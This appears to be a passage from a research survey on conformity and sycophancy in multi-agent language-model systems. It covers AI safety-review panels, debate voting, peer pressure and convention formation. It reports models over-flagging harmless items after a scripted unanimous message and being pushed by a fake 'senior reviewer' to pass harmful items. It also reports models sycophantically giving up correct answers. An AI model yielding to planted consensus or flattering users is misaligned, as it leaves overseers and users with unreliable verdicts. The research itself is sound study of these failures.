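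False alarms rose by 20 points when peers abstained and none gave a label. Averaged over three of the datasets, Gemma's harm rating rose from 0.6 when it answered alone to 7.6 after six abstentions, and OLMo called every item in those datasets unsafe, harmful or not. Comparing the wrong-peer condition only with the models' answers alone would have attributed a 51-point rise to the wrong label, which accounts for 31 of those points.

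The silent-peer control does not show why the models changed. Hu and Qu did not repeat the question without peers, so the rise could come from being asked again or from the abstentions, which a model might treat as a sign that something is wrong with the question. The control also differs from the main condition in length and in the peers' names. As in Hu and Qu's tests without named speakers, the repeated label may matter more than its attribution to six peers.

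### From six error rates to one verdict

The binomial sum shows roughly how a panel can do worse than its members. For a false alarm, at least four of six models must err. If each errs with probability 0.565, the rate under silent peers, the panel's rate is

15 × 0.565⁴ × 0.435² + 6 × 0.565⁵ × 0.435 + 0.565⁶ = 0.289 + 0.150 + 0.033 = 0.472.

At 0.875, the rate under wrong peers, the three terms are 0.137, 0.385 and 0.449, which add up to 0.971. So the message raises the average model's false-alarm rate by 31 percentage points and, in this calculation, the panel's by 50.

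The observed panel rates were 43.0 and 100 per cent rather than 47 and 97 because the calculation used the same error rate for all six models, whereas their actual rates were very unequal. Under silent peers, Gemma and OLMo flagged nearly everything in the three datasets for which Hu and Qu give details. If these two always flag and the other four each flag 35 per cent of harmless items, the average is 56.7 per cent, close to the observed one. The panel then gives a false alarm whenever at least two of the other four err, which happens 43.7 per cent of the time. Under wrong peers, if five models always flag and the sixth does so a quarter of the time, the average is exactly 87.5 per cent and the panel flags everything.

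The number of flags varies less when the models have unequal rates than when they have equal ones. With silent peers, the models cast 3.4 flags on average, fewer than the four required, so less variation means fewer false alarms. The panel's error rises with wrong peers because the average is 5.25 flags, and with less variation the count hardly ever falls below four. Hu and Qu used each model's measured rate in the same way to get the predictions of 43.9 and 100 per cent in the table.

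The row for models judging alone shows the other kind of failure, in which the panel does worse because its models tend to misjudge the same items. The panel's false-alarm rate was 21.6 per cent, two and a half times the 8.6 per cent that independent errors would produce. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.33, so by Kohli's formula the six models were worth about 2.3 independent votes. After the wrong message, almost every model flagged almost everything, so almost any degree of correlation would have produced a panel rate of 100 per cent. The perfect match between prediction and observation in the last row is therefore weak evidence that the errors were independent.

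### Why the panel raised false alarms but missed little

When the peers' label contradicted the one a model had given when its peers were silent, the models switched to "unsafe" in 75.3 per cent of cases and to "safe" in only 16.8 per cent. The peers in these comparisons were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The table also shows a separate test in which one "senior reviewer" declared items safe that a model had correctly flagged as harmful.

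| Model | Six peers: to "unsafe" | Six peers: to "safe" | Senior reviewer: to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 18.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% (24 cases) | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% | 17.2% | 32.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | no cases | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages hide considerable differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers in both directions and accounted for about two thirds of all switches to "safe", while Qwen2.5-32B mostly did not follow them. Only Llama and Mistral, and perhaps Gemma, were clearly easier to push towards caution than away from it.

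Safety training is one possible reason, since it may teach a model that letting harmful content through is worse than flagging something harmless. Another is the order of the options. "Unsafe" was always option A and "safe" option B, so a model that falls back on the first option when asked again would look cautious. OLMo's behaviour under silent peers fits this explanation. Running the test again with the letters swapped would distinguish between the two.

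When wrong peers called harmful items safe, the average model's miss rate rose from 8.2 to 22.1 per cent, but the panel's rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 per cent. The panel misses a harmful item if three or more of its six models call it safe, and only Qwen2.5-7B reliably switched. One model switching on every harmful item would raise the average by at most 16.7 points, so Qwen2.5-7B alone could account for most of the increase in the average without changing the panel's verdict.

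It would be unwise to rely on this protection, because a panel that resists one wrong message may fail badly with another. The senior reviewer's message moved Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B towards "safe" more often than six peers did. Hu and Qu do not report how the panel voted after that message, but if the models switched independently at the rates in the last column, at least three of the six would call a harmful item safe about 44 per cent of the time.

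Newer models do not reliably resist wrong peers better than older ones. On roughly 40 harmless items from each of three datasets, wrong peers changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict every time, GPT-4o mini's in 78 to 95 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 mini's in 8 to 20 per cent, and that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most recent, in 12 to 58 per cent. With silent peers, these models changed fewer than 10 per cent of their verdicts, so the large effect of merely asking again may be limited to the open models.

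The main limit on all these results is that the six panel members never interacted. They all read the same scripted message, and none saw how the others had voted. The experiment shows what a unanimous wrong message does once it is in every prompt, but not how often a live group would produce one. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on about 5 per cent of items, which gives a rough idea of the rate among judges who have not yet spoken to each other. In practice, such a message might also come from a summary or a planted text.

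Shared context can also push voters in opposite directions, and those shifts partly cancel out in a vote. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some language-model judges rated the same answers higher once they could see what the other agents had said, while others rated them lower.

### Overturning a majority

A program could try to recognise when the majority is wrong and side with the minority. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Minority Sentinel*, using live debates among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents answered alone, debated for two rounds and voted. The final vote split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone agent was right in 175 of those cases (25.5 per cent). The majority vote was correct on 74.3 per cent of all questions. A perfect rule for choosing between the two sides would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

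Such a rule should switch to the minority's answer only when there is good reason to think that this particular minority is more likely to be right. A wrong switch lowers accuracy as much as a correct one raises it, and the majority is right about three times as often as the minority, so always siding with the minority would lower accuracy by 19 points.

He and colleagues trained a classifier built from decision trees on 22 features of the debate. Some describe the agents' behaviour, such as who changed position, who introduced new arguments and how often others endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments' quality. The table compares the classifier with a GPT-4o judge that read the debate and picked a side directly.

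| | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |

The judge rescued a larger number of correct minorities but overruled an even larger number of correct majorities. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents. The judge may also have overturned majorities too readily, since it didn't have to be nearly certain, whereas the classifier had to clear a high threshold.

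The classifier's gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the threshold for each of the six benchmarks that gave the best result on the same questions they reported. This also makes the improvement on every benchmark less impressive, since a high enough threshold prevents nearly all flips and therefore nearly all losses. With one threshold for all six, also chosen after seeing the results, the gain was 1.1 points. It was largest in school maths, where all 11 flips were correct, perhaps because an agent that points out an arithmetic mistake leaves clear signs in the debate. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the classifier flipped only one vote.

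It also seems that either the questions were unusually hard for these agents or the personalities in their prompts held them back. Their vote was right on 70.8 per cent of the GSM8K questions, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 93.2 per cent on GSM8K in Wynn and colleagues' tests. On easier questions, lone dissenters might be right less than a quarter of the time. In addition, He and colleagues did not compare their rule with a vote on the agents' first answers, so the classifier may partly be correcting errors that the debate introduced.

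A rule of this kind can't help when the vote is unanimous. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats some agreement as suspicious in itself. When a panel of fact-checking models accepts a type of claim that its members tend to get wrong together, the system sends the claim to be checked against evidence instead of trusting the vote. The check takes more work per claim, but it adds information that the panel did not have.

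### Secret and public votes

In the panels above, every member votes without seeing the other votes. If agents vote in turn and can see the tally, early votes influence later ones. Suppose five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time on their own, and each adopts an answer as soon as two others have voted for it. The first three private opinions then decide the result, so the group is right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.3 per cent in a secret vote. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the margin becomes misleading because the count is always five to nothing or four to one. A unanimous result is right only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in a secret vote.

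Evidence from human voters fits this pattern. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) examines online communities that decide by public votes cast one after another. Later voters tended to defer to the earlier discussion, so large margins overstated how many people had looked into the matter independently. The decisions were still sound, at least by the outcomes that could be observed.

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden and visible voting among GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on GPQA-Diamond questions. At each step, an agent could write a new answer or vote for an existing one, and a new answer cancelled the votes so far. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1 per cent of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8 per cent when agents could see earlier votes. For answers by GPT-5, the rate rose from 40 to 80 per cent.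 Some agents gave an answer's existing majority as their reason for choosing it.

The rate was already high when votes were hidden because a good answer tends to attract both the first vote and the later ones. Its increase when votes were visible shows that early choices gained more weight. Tian and colleagues report no accuracy for visible votes, so we can't conclude that the group chose worse. The agents could also read the reasons behind earlier votes, so some may have been persuaded by those reasons rather than by the vote count.

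Voting also changed when Tian and colleagues revealed which model wrote each answer. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4 per cent of the time, up from 81.0 per cent when the names were hidden, and its answers won 40.9 per cent of the questions, up from 29.8 per cent. Ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 per cent.

The order in which agents speak can affect a debate before any vote. *When Order Matters* (2026) compares debates in which the same models answer the same questions in opposite speaking orders, and reports a bias connected with speaking first. The paper distinguishes this from a layout effect, in which viewpoints placed later in a single prompt have more influence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity to early choices in much larger populations.

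Developers can quite easily prevent agents from copying each other's votes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, withholds all votes until voting closes. The program that runs the discussion can do this, or each agent can first submit a coded version of its vote that it can't change later. But hiding votes only stops agents from being influenced by each other's votes. Hu and Qu's reviewers voted in secret, but the message they had all read beforehand was enough to make the panel flag every harmless item.

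## Whether a model's score on one test carries over to another

Developers who assemble a debate or a panel usually have test results for each model by itself. Accuracy on those tests can mislead them, as it did with the panel that flagged every harmless item after one wrong message. A test of how readily each model gives in to pressure might be more useful, but only if the models that give in on the test also do so under other kinds of pressure, on other questions and in live groups.

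### One user and three peers

In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Long Zhang and Wei-neng Chen measured two rates in 15 models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, InternLM and GLM. The sycophancy rate is how often a model gave in to a single user who spoke with authority. The conformity rate is how often it gave in to three scripted agents that agreed with each other and existed only as text in the prompt. The questions came from a set of 2,995 MMLU and MMLU-Pro items that Zhang and Chen chose because models could answer them without pressure, but not so easily that pressure would have no effect.

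Models that gave in to the user more often (sycophancy) also tended to give in to the agents more often (conformity). The best-fitting line was conformity = 0.84 × sycophancy + 0.08, which predicts that a model yielding to the user in 30 per cent of cases will yield to the agents in about 33 per cent. Differences in sycophancy accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in conformity (R² = 0.31, a correlation of about 0.56). Knowing a model's sycophancy rate therefore reduces the typical error in guessing its conformity rate by only about 17 per cent.

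Fifteen models are too few to support Zhang and Chen's conclusion that susceptibility to authority "reliably predicts" susceptibility to consensus. The correlation is 0.56, with a standard 95 per cent interval of about 0.06 to 0.83. A developer mostly wants to know which of two models will yield less to peers. If both rates are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.56 means that the model that yields less to a user will also yield less to peers about 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. At the two ends of the interval, the figure would be 52 and 81 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because models from one family share much of their training and are not fully independent.

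Even a firm correlation would not prove that some models have a general tendency to give in. Both rates came from the same pool of questions, so a model that knew the answers less well would probably yield more in both tests. Hussain and Nielbo found such a link between accuracy and conformity. A model that changes its answers whenever anyone asks again, like Qwen3-Plus in Hao and colleagues' experiment, would also score high on both. The published correlation does not adjust for accuracy or for this instability.

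### Evidence from inside the models

Zhang and Chen also argue that the two behaviours share an internal mechanism. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they recorded the internal activity just before the answer with no pressure, with pressure from a user and with pressure from the three agents. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recordings differ most, and plotted the results in two dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds of pressure moved the activity in similar directions away from the recordings made without pressure, into a shared region that Zhang and Chen call a "compliance subspace".

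The plots make a shared cause plausible in those two models, but they do not show that the shared direction causes a model to yield. Both pressured prompts state the wrong answer and the neutral prompt does not, and this difference alone could move the activity in a common direction. A useful control would be to state the wrong answer without a speaker, as Hu and Qu did. Causation could be tested by removing the shared direction and checking whether the model then resisted both kinds of pressure.

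The third model, InternLM3-8B, fits the account less well. User pressure moved its activity mainly along one axis of the plot and peer pressure mainly along the other. Zhang and Chen still count this as alignment because the angle between the two shifts is below 90 degrees. Yet they describe InternLM3-8B as highly susceptible to both kinds of pressure, so scoring high on both tests does not seem to require closely aligned directions.

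They also propose a rule for when a model gives in. Let L be the score that a model assigns to an answer before it converts scores into probabilities. The social signal S is how much pressure raises the wrong answer's score, and the information signal I is the right answer's lead without pressure:

S = L(wrong, pressure) − L(wrong, no pressure)

I = L(right, no pressure) − L(wrong, no pressure)

Under this rule, the model should yield when S is greater than I. Straight lines fitted to the two signals classified 86 per cent of cases correctly for Qwen2.5-7B, 90 per cent for InternLM3-8B and 73 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. But S − I equals L(wrong, pressure) − L(right, no pressure), so the condition holds whenever the wrong answer's score under pressure exceeds the right answer's score without it, which is close to a description of yielding. Calculating S also requires the model's response to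 the pressure, so the rule cannot predict how the model will respond to an untested kind of pressure.

Other work on model internals gives reasons to doubt a single mechanism, because it shows that behaviours that look like one tendency from outside can be separate inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. Each had its own internal direction, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one without affecting the others. They did not compare yielding to a user with yielding to peers, so those two might still share a direction.

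Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast the middle-layer effect of peer pressure with the late-layer shift that another study found when a model adopts one user's opinion. They also cite work that places sycophancy towards users in the middle layers, so the location does not establish whether the two behaviours have different mechanisms.

Their behavioural results show how much such comparisons depend on presentation. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions for which it had given the correct answer a probability above 0.8 when answering alone.

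| Who supported the wrong answer | Gave up the correct answer |
|---|---|
| One user, insisting | 44.0% |
| One user, in a message as long as the three peers' | 45.5% |
| Three unnamed perspectives, with arguments | 35.75% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% |
| Three named models, with arguments and the same line | 75.75% |
| The same, placed where the model's own earlier replies go | 97.75% |

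Three sources were either less persuasive than one user or more than twice as persuasive, depending on the version of the test. A correlation between sycophancy and conformity rates across 15 models could therefore change with the wording of either test.

### The same pressure on different questions

A model's rank is much more stable when only the questions change and their format stays the same. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo ranked their 23 models separately on each set of questions, by how often four wrong peers overturned a correct answer. The table compares those rankings with Zhang and Chen's result. The last column estimates how often two models would rank in the same order on both tests, again assuming roughly normal distributions.

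| Tests compared | Models | Correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GPQA, four wrong peers | 23 | 0.97 | 93% |
| MMLU and SimpleQA, four wrong peers | 23 | 0.74 | 77% |
| GPQA and SimpleQA, four wrong peers | 23 | 0.65 | 73% |
| One user and three peers | 15 | 0.56 | 69% |

The first three figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact rates. A noisy test could not reach 0.97, so measurement error probably explains little of the drop to 0.74 and 0.65. However, the SimpleQA rates may be noisier because another model graded the free-text answers.

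Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest of the 23 models on both multiple-choice exams, but it gave up 63.0 per cent of its correct SimpleQA answers, not far below the pool's average. A developer who chose it for its exam results would have gained little resistance to conformity on questions that ask for a name or a date.

One likely reason is that conformity fell as accuracy rose on the exams but hardly at all on SimpleQA. The format may also matter, because on both exams the peers name a letter and the model replies with one. Some of the 0.97 could therefore reflect how each model treats lettered options. Asking the exam questions without options would separate the two explanations.

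Larger reversals appear when different teams test the same model. Unanimous wrong peers raised Mistral-7B's harmful rate only slightly in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but in Hu and Qu's safety reviews such peers almost always moved it from "safe" to "unsafe". Zhang and Chen describe Qwen2.5-7B as relatively robust, yet it abandoned nearly all its correct answers when it faced the simulated peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

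Zhang and Chen's results show a similar reversal. When three agents pressed Qwen2.5-7B aggressively, it yielded in more than 60 per cent of cases even when it had been almost certain of its answer. InternLM3-8B, their example of a susceptible model, hardly ever yielded when it had rated the right answer more than 0.6 higher in probability than the wrong one. Which model looks safer therefore depends on how confident the two are in their answers to the test questions.

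### Task, model and type of pressure

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied the task, the model and the type of pressure in a single experiment. They tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3, with reasoning switched off. Each model answered 200 questions, and after each answer a scripted user pushed for a particular alternative three times, more directly each time. The user only repeated the alternative in one version, and in twelve others also added a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority, popularity or emotion.

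The researchers excluded conversations in which the model supported the user's alternative from the start. The table shows how often the model supported that alternative at the end of the remaining conversations.

| Task | What the user pushed for | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | A wrong answer | 1.3% |
| Shallow logic puzzle | An answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| Deep logic puzzle | An answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% |
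| Unknowable quantity | An exact value | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | One side | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | One option | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts adoption from the three factors and their interactions. They measured its fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than the overall adoption rate and 1 if they are perfect. The full model reached 0.523. Leaving out the task lowered R² by 0.485, leaving out the model's identity by 0.139 and leaving out the type of pressure by 0.009.

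The three losses add up to 0.633, more than the 0.523 there was to lose, because each loss includes the factor's interactions with the others, so the sum counts every interaction twice. If the contributions are additive, which is only roughly true of this kind of statistical model, interactions account for the extra 0.11, nearly all of it between language model and task. That would leave only about 0.03 for some language models yielding more than others overall. By this estimate, language models differ much more in which tasks they yield on than in how much they yield overall.

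Individual results fit this estimate. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's wrong answer to deep puzzles more often than GPT-5.6 Luna did (19.2 against 12.5 per cent), but endorsed the user's personal choices less often (44.2 against 91.0 per cent). Gemini 3 Flash asserted an unknowable value in 35.6 per cent of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never did. On contested policy, the rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 51.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

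Even within one kind of task, a test may be too easy to show differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the user's answer in 5.3 per cent of conversations when four clues were enough to refute it, and in 63.2 per cent when eight were needed. Claude Sonnet 5's rate stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7 per cent at twelve. These figures come from only three puzzles for each number of clues, but adoption rose with the number of clues in all eight models.

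The task explains a large share of the variation partly because Yang and colleagues chose such different tasks. They included facts that models almost never concede and personal choices that models usually endorse, where agreeing isn't an error. The task would explain less if they had used only exam questions, because models can differ greatly on those, as they did on MMLU in Hussain and Nielbo's study.

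Many of the models that yielded on deep puzzles did not have a correct answer to begin with. Models adopted the user's answer in 3.5 per cent of cases when they had solved the puzzle in at least 80 per cent of their other conversations, and in 35.5 per cent when they had solved it in at most 20 per cent. A low yielding rate may therefore mean only that the test was within the model's abilities, in which case the rate will not carry over to harder questions.

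A model's score may also not carry over from one reasoning setting to another. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle or a system of equations in 548 conversations, and neither did GPT-5.6 Luna in 648. Claude's result excludes some of the hardest problems because it ran out of tokens on them. Reasoning hardly changed how often GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed personal choices (89.6 per cent, down from 91.0).

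The type of pressure mattered little, but all of it came from one user. Even an appeal to popularity was only the user's claim that other people agreed, so the experiment does not show that real peers would have had the same effect.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the same model's sycophancy varies with the number of turns, the feedback it receives and its chances to reconsider. The paper reports a correlation of −0.16 between the models' baseline truth-bias, a tendency to accept statements as true, and how often they later gave in. With only six models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.75, so the result is little evidence for or against a link.

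### The same models alone and in live discussion

Very few studies test how readily each model yields on its own and then put the same models in a live group. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests six Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the single-agent test, a user asserts a wrong answer to an MMLU question, and the model replies that the user is "correct" or "incorrect". In the live discussion, all six models judge the user's assertion, read each other's one-word verdicts and judge again over several rounds.

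When tested alone, Qwen2.5-14B was the most sycophantic model. It agreed with the user on half of the questions in some subjects, while Qwen2.5-32B almost never agreed. But in discussion, the smaller models changed their verdicts most often. Sycophancy and verdict changes are only loosely comparable, because a model can also change its verdict from wrong to right. Kasprova and colleagues do not report a correlation between the scores before and after discussion. With six models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

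When each agent saw its peers ranked by their solo scores, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", the majority's final accuracy rose by 10.5 points, and by 14 points on subjects not used in the scoring. The solo scores therefore seem to contain some information about which peers to trust in a discussion.

The user was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every assertion would have scored 100 per cent. The explanation of the labels hinted at this by referring to "the user's incorrect stance", which may account for some of the improvement. Random rankings generally reduced sycophancy by less than the real ones, which suggests that the hint was not the whole cause. But the scores measure yielding to a user, and nobody in this study measured how the six models responded to scripted peers.

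### Setting an agent's agreeableness

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, set each agent's disposition instead of measuring it. A system prompt placed the agent at one of eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. The agents, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, then debated for five rounds. The researchers tried every combination of levels, including agents with no such instruction. The table shows accuracy for two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA.

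| Pair | Better model alone | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 85.50% | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

The Qwen pair did worst when both agents were peacemakers. The best combinations usually paired a more agreeable agent with a less agreeable one, although the mixed pair in the table did best with two troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations on either of Yao and colleagues' benchmarks was 5.9 points, for the mixed pair on MMLU-Pro. When a separate judge decided the debate, changing how agreeable the judge was made little difference.

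The 1.9-point range for the Qwen pair is the gap between the best and worst of 45 combinations, so randomness could explain much of it. If repeated runs of one combination typically varied by about five of the 1,221 questions, 45 identical combinations would produce a gap of that size. The general decline in accuracy as agents became more agreeable is better evidence of a real effect, though a small one.

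These experiments show what happens to a group when the same model becomes more or less agreeable. A developer comparing two models has a different problem, because the models also differ in knowledge, in how well they argue and in how they respond to prompts. An instruction to be agreeable may also change more than agreeableness, for example by making an agent's arguments shorter or vaguer. Yao and colleagues did not check whether a peacemaker yields more in a single-agent test, so their agreeableness levels cannot be matched to sycophancy or conformity rates.

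In these debates, the experimenters knew each agent's intended disposition exactly but could predict little about the group's accuracy from it. Agreeable agents accept more corrections as well as more errors, and these effects can largely cancel out.

Yao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 between an agent's sycophancy score and how often it ended with a wrong answer after a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. GPT-5 mini assigned the score by reading the same debates and looking for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning. The correlation suggests that agents that gave up correct answers often did so by echoing their peers. It does not supply the strong predictor that other studies lack, because it does not show that anyone could have identified those agents beforehand.

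### Ability as a predictor of group behaviour

Results from ordinary benchmarks might predict group behaviour better than a test of yielding does. Hashemi and colleagues tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using live populations in which every agent ran the same model. The agents took turns choosing four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. In some populations, they could see how many recommendations each song had already received. The researchers measured herding by how far the final shares of recommendations differed from those in a population of the same model that saw no counts.

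Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, herded less. The rank correlation was −0.85 when the songs appeared in order of popularity and −0.55 when the agents saw the counts in random order. The second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The five models that reason before answering also tended to have high index scores, so reasoning may explain part of the link.

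The agents were choosing songs, which had no correct answer, and they exchanged no arguments, so the result may not extend to debate. The most susceptible model also changed with the set-up. Gemma 3 4B departed furthest from its independent choices when popularity determined the order, but Gemma 3 27B departed furthest when popularity did not affect the order.

YS found almost no correlation (0.07) between capability and conformity to a stated norm across eight models. The instruction to fit in may have overridden any effect of capability. Eight models are also too few to rule out a substantial positive or negative correlation.

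### Why scripted and live pressure differ

In Ni and Zou's experiments on silent dissent, the same four models faced scripted peers and also debated live, which allows a rough comparison between the two settings. Llama-3.1-8B yielded most in both. But Qwen3.6-27B gave in to scripted peers in 39 per cent of cases and hardly ever switched from a correct answer to a live peer's wrong one.

The difference arises partly because live peers rarely all make the same mistake. Suppose an agent starts with the correct answer and debates three peers, each wrong 20 per cent of the time. The peers err independently, but those that are wrong all give the same answer. The table compares two invented models.

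| Wrong peers | How often this happens | Model A yields | Model B yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 38.4% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 9.6% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 60% | 30% |

On the usual test with unanimous peers, model A appears twice as conformist as model B. In the debate, however, model A gives up its correct answer 3.2 per cent of the time (0.384 × 0.02 + 0.096 × 0.20 + 0.008 × 0.60), compared with 6.0 per cent for model B. The ranking reverses because a model in the debate hardly ever faces peers who all give the same wrong answer, as it does in the test.

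Real peers' errors are correlated, so unanimous mistakes are more common than in this example. Those mistakes also cluster on hard questions, where the agent is likely to be unsure and quicker to yield. Scripting wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike doesn't reproduce this pattern.

Live agents also affect the pressure they later face. Hashemi and colleagues point out that conformity experiments leave out this feedback when the experimenter supplies the majority's answer. If an agent gives in during round 1, the remaining correct agents have one fewer ally in round 2. If they then give in too, nobody is left to correct the first agent in round 3.

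## Predicting a group from the measured responses of its members

Feedback of this kind makes a group harder, but not impossible, to predict. If a researcher knows how likely an agent is to give each answer in every situation it can meet, a program can simulate the whole group without calling the language model again. The program draws one agent's answer from those probabilities, updates what the other agents see, and repeats. Several studies from 2026 have tried this, mostly on questions of opinion or taste.

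### Agents that try to pick the same word

Flint and colleagues simulated groups in which every agent runs the same model, and published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five meetings, with both words and the result, but doesn't mention the rest of the group.

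Each meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers report that simulations using the model's measured probabilities for each memory closely matched runs with live models.

For four models and 11 word pairs, they then compared the word a group settled on with the model's preference before its first meeting. In groups of 24, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both showed the following patterns.

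| Word pair | An agent's first choice | The group's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more often than the leaning alone would suggest |
| White, African | No leaning | "African" |
| straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | "gay" |

Interaction can therefore amplify, create or reverse a preference. The first choice also does not predict differences between models. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

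If agents had a fixed preference that ignored their memories, interaction could only amplify it. A reversal requires agents to respond more strongly to one word than to the other. Suppose that agents in a simpler game remember only their last partner's word. With no memory, they choose "red" 60 per cent of the time. After a partner has said "red", they choose it 70 per cent of the time, but after a partner has said "blue", they choose "blue" 95 per cent of the time. In a large group, the share choosing "red" then falls from 60 per cent to 44, 34 and 27 in successive rounds, and settles at 14. Testing an agent without peers would reveal only the 60 per cent. The other two probabilities determine the final share, and a researcher can measure both on a single agent.

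Group size also matters. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose steadily with group size.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, a couple of matches fill everyone's memory with the same word, so the outcome depends heavily on chance. In a larger group, early chance matches average out, and the small asymmetry in the agents' responses decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and word pair to about ten thousand for another. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested five agents and then deployed ten could therefore see the preferred word change, even with the same model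 and prompt.

Agents are instructed to maximise their points, which they earn by matching, so some conformity is built into the instructions. The prompt also asks the model to predict what "Player 1" will choose rather than to play the game. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these preferences still grew with group size, but the researchers have not established whether reversals also occur in this version.

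### A pull towards the majority and a built-in leaning

Agents can also follow a majority when nothing rewards them for it. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* studied choices between options that agents had no reason to prefer. How strongly agents followed the majority depended on the model's ability and the size of the group, and each model had a critical size beyond which its groups no longer reached agreement. Groups of 50 always reached agreement with some models and never did with others.

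In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) extended this work to options on which models do have leanings. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 27B, on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from cats or dogs to gun control. At each step, a program picks one of 50 agents, shows it a list of the other 49 with the opinion each supports, and asks which one it wants to support. The agent doesn't see its own earlier opinion, and the list contains no reasons.

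Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m is 1 if all support A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if all support B. The published curve for the probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their leaning, which is positive if they favour A. The curve fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair.

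On average, the agents' new choices reproduce the group's existing split when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. Agents whose peers are evenly split then choose A about 60 per cent of the time, so B is the opinion they disfavour. The table shows what the agents choose as support for B grows.

| Agents supporting B | Chance that the next agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40.1% |
| 55% | 50.0% |
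| 60% | 59.9% |
| 70% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 94.3% |
| 96.5% | 96.5% |

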